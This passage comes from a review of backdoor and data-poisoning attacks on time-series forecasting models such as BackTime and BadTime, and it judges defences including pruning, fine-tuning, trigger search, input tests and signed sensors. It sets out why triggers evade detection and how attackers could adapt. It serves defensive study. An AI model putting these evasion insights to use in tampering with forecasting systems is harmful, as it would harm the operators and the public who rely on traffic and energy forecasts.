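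Someone who tampers with sensors will struggle to reach half of them, but someone who prepares the whole file can poison every channel as easily as a few. Poisoning every channel doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on PEMS03, BackTime's triggered error was 13.0 with every channel poisoned and 14.2 with 30% poisoned. The clean error was higher with every channel poisoned, at 21.4 compared with 17.6, so a victim who knew what accuracy to expect might notice. Otherwise, the victim would have to rely on TimeGuard's less consistent protection, or compare the file with its original source if there is one.

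False alarms are a smaller problem, except on datasets with few channels. SafeTime flagged eight of the 21 weather channels in unpoisoned data, and the average clean error rose by 4.4%. When DEBA-MTS attacked six weather channels, SafeTime flagged those and nine others. The defender then had to estimate 15 channels from the remaining six, which removed the backdoor but tripled the clean error from 10.1 to 30.3.

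SafeTime also needs channels that predict one another well, because the defender rebuilds a flagged channel from the others. Data from most traffic detectors and electricity customers meet this requirement, but a dataset of unrelated measurements would not.

### Repairing a model that someone else trained

A client who outsources training can't use SafeTime or TimeGuard as intended. SafeTime would find nothing in the client's own data if the attacker had left the data clean. TimeGuard has to run during training, so the client would have to train the model in-house to use it, and would then not need the contractor.

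The client does have clean data and a finished model. Xiang and colleagues tested three ways of using them to remove BadTime from TimesNet. Pruning removed the 90% of channels in the network's last block that were least active on clean data. Fine-tuning trained the whole model for ten more epochs on clean data, and fine-pruning did both.

They measured how much of the backdoor each repair removed:

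removal rate = (P_repaired − P_backdoored) / (P_clean − P_backdoored)

P is the triggered error of the repaired, backdoored or clean-trained model. A rate of 0% means the backdoor is intact, and 100% means the repaired model is as far from the attacker's target as a clean-trained one.

| Dataset | Share of the training data used | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
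| ETTh1 | 5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 67.9% |
| ETTh1 | 10% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| ETTh1 | 20% | 34.2% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| ETTh1 | 50% | 34.2% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 5% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 53.5% |
| ETTm1 | 10% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 69.4% |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 28.4% | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| ETTm1 | 50% | 28.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Weather | 5% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Weather | 10% | 12.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
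| Weather | 20% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| Weather | 50% | 12.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |

Pruning relies on a backdoor sitting in neurons that ordinary inputs rarely use. BadTime's trigger starts as a copy of real readings, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that the network therefore processes it with the same neurons as normal data. Fine-tuning works better but needs a lot of data. On the weather data, even the best repair removed only about a fifth of the backdoor when it used 5% of the training data. The error between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target would still be roughly 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the backdoored model and 0.80 for a clean-trained one.

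With half of the data, the best repair on each dataset removed at least 94% of the backdoor. But Xiang and colleagues point out that a client who makes such a repair has repeated much of the training they paid someone else to do. Training a model from scratch might then be simpler and would leave less doubt.

The client also has no easy way to tell whether a repair has worked. Clean error stayed within 0.05 of a clean-trained model's in every case, whether most of the backdoor was gone or most of it remained. Fine-pruning was clearly the best method on ETTh1 and ETTm1, but on the weather data plain fine-tuning was much better with half the data. A client who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the removal rate, so they have to choose a method without knowing which will work.

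These results may also overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker in the tests did not prepare for repairs. An attacker who expected fine-tuning could simulate it during training and adjust the backdoor to survive it.

A client with enough money but little computing skill could hire two unconnected contractors to build a model each, then run both models on the live feed. If only one model had a backdoor, the two forecasts would diverge sharply when the trigger appeared. Forecasts from models without backdoors also differ, especially about the distant future, so the client would have to decide how large a difference to treat as suspicious.

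### Searching a model for its trigger

A defender who worked out the trigger could confirm that a model has a backdoor and watch for the trigger in the live feed. For a classifier, the defender can take each possible class in turn and search for a small change that pushes most inputs into it. A forecasting model has no classes to search through, and the attacker's target could be any curve on any channel.

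Kotowski and colleagues organised the Trojan Horse Hunt, a competition based on the European Space Agency's satellite data. Participants received 45 backdoored models that forecast satellite telemetry and had to reconstruct the trigger hidden in each one, including its shape, size and duration. The organisers also gave them real telemetry without triggers and a reference model trained on it.

A clean reference model helps a great deal, because a participant can look for inputs on which it and the backdoored model disagree. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the competition assumed access to clean data and to clean models with the same architecture. The client in BadTime has clean data but no clean model. A client who had one could deploy it and discard the contractor's. The competition's setting fits an operator who regularly updates a model and still has an older version they trust.

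The competition's triggers were also fixed patterns, so finding them is more like finding BadTime's trigger, which is one set of values, than finding BackTime's, which changes with the recent readings. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models, no practical search can find the backdoor.

### Testing each input before the model uses it

A victim who can't trust the data or the model can still try to detect the trigger when it arrives. Three of the older defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted disturb the input or the model and check how the forecast responds. In STRIP, the defender mixes the input with 100 clean windows, one at a time, and suspects a trigger if the forecast hardly changes. In TeCo, the defender corrupts the input in four ways, such as adding noise or smoothing it, and checks whether the forecast is much more sensitive to some corruptions than to others. In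 IBD-PSC, the defender alters some of the model's parameters and looks for forecasts that stay unusually constant.

The table shows the results on PEMS03. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test did no better than guessing.

| Test | AUC, BackTime | AUC, random trigger | Time for 200 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 2.5 seconds |
| STRIP | 0.501 | 0.518 | 278 seconds |
| TeCo | 0.478 | 0.563 | 38 seconds |
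| IBD-PSC | 0.486 | 0.364 | 10 seconds |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these tests are too slow for real-time use as well as too weak. The weakness is the bigger problem, because STRIP can't tell triggered inputs from clean ones. It also made forecasting over 100 times slower, but each forecast still took only 1.4 seconds, which hardly matters to a traffic system that issues one every five minutes.

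Some AUCs were far below 0.5, meaning the test usually rated triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. For SimpleTM on the weather data, IBD-PSC's AUC against the random trigger was 0.047. Reversing the score would have raised this to 0.953, but with TimesNet it would have lowered the AUC from 0.573 to 0.427, which is worse than guessing. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether a high or a low score indicates a trigger.

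The operator can also blur the trigger instead of detecting it. Randomised smoothing does this by averaging the forecasts from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. When Obioma and colleagues tried it against BackTime, 77.6% of triggered forecasts were still closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, compared with 79.5% without smoothing.

### Checking where readings come from

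Anomaly detectors also missed most of BadTime's triggers, which suggests that checking the readings alone may not be enough to catch them. An operator can instead try to make false readings harder to insert.

Authenticated sensors attach a cryptographic signature to each reading, and the receiver rejects any reading whose signature doesn't match. Signatures would stop an attacker from changing readings in transit, provided each message also carried the time so that the attacker couldn't resend an old one. They wouldn't detect a false reading caused by cotton in an air monitor, because the monitor would sign it as usual.

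Sensor signatures would protect against an intruder in an upstream database only if they reached the forecaster with the data they cover. They would not cover the five-minute figures and estimates that PeMS calculates from sensor reports, so an intruder could change those numbers undetected unless the forecaster also received the original signed reports and repeated the calculation.

Signatures would also protect the stored data that the next model learns from. BackTime's attacker rewrites readings after seeing what followed them, and the edited readings would not match their signatures. An attacker would have to falsify the readings when the sensors produced them, without knowing which moments would be hard to forecast.

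Comparing sources can catch some of what signatures miss. Obioma and colleagues measured how well the other channels in a dataset predict each channel's value at the same moment. For a typical PEMS03 detector, the other detectors explained 98.4% of the variation on clean days, which leaves an error of about 0.13 standard deviations. For a typical electricity customer, the figures were 92.7% and about 0.27.

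BackTime's trigger values stay within 0.2 standard deviations of the last genuine reading. When traffic is steady, a difference of that size would be only slightly larger than the ordinary error for a traffic detector, and smaller than the error for an electricity customer, so an operator couldn't raise an alarm about every such reading. The false values would stand out more when traffic was changing quickly, because the real figure would have moved away from the last genuine reading. Cruder tampering is much easier to catch this way, as the comparison with neighbouring stations in Xi'an showed.

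As Obioma and colleagues note, false readings designed with knowledge of the system can get past checks that compare sensors with one another. An attacker who controls one sensor has little room to do this, because any large change will conflict with the readings from neighbouring sensors, but one who controls 107 can change whole groups of neighbours together so that their readings agree.

Checking a suspect reading against others is most useful when the readings come from organisations that don't share equipment, such as a transport department with road sensors and a navigation company with records of vehicle speeds. If every detector's figures pass through one database, an intruder there can change both the suspect reading and the readings used to check it.
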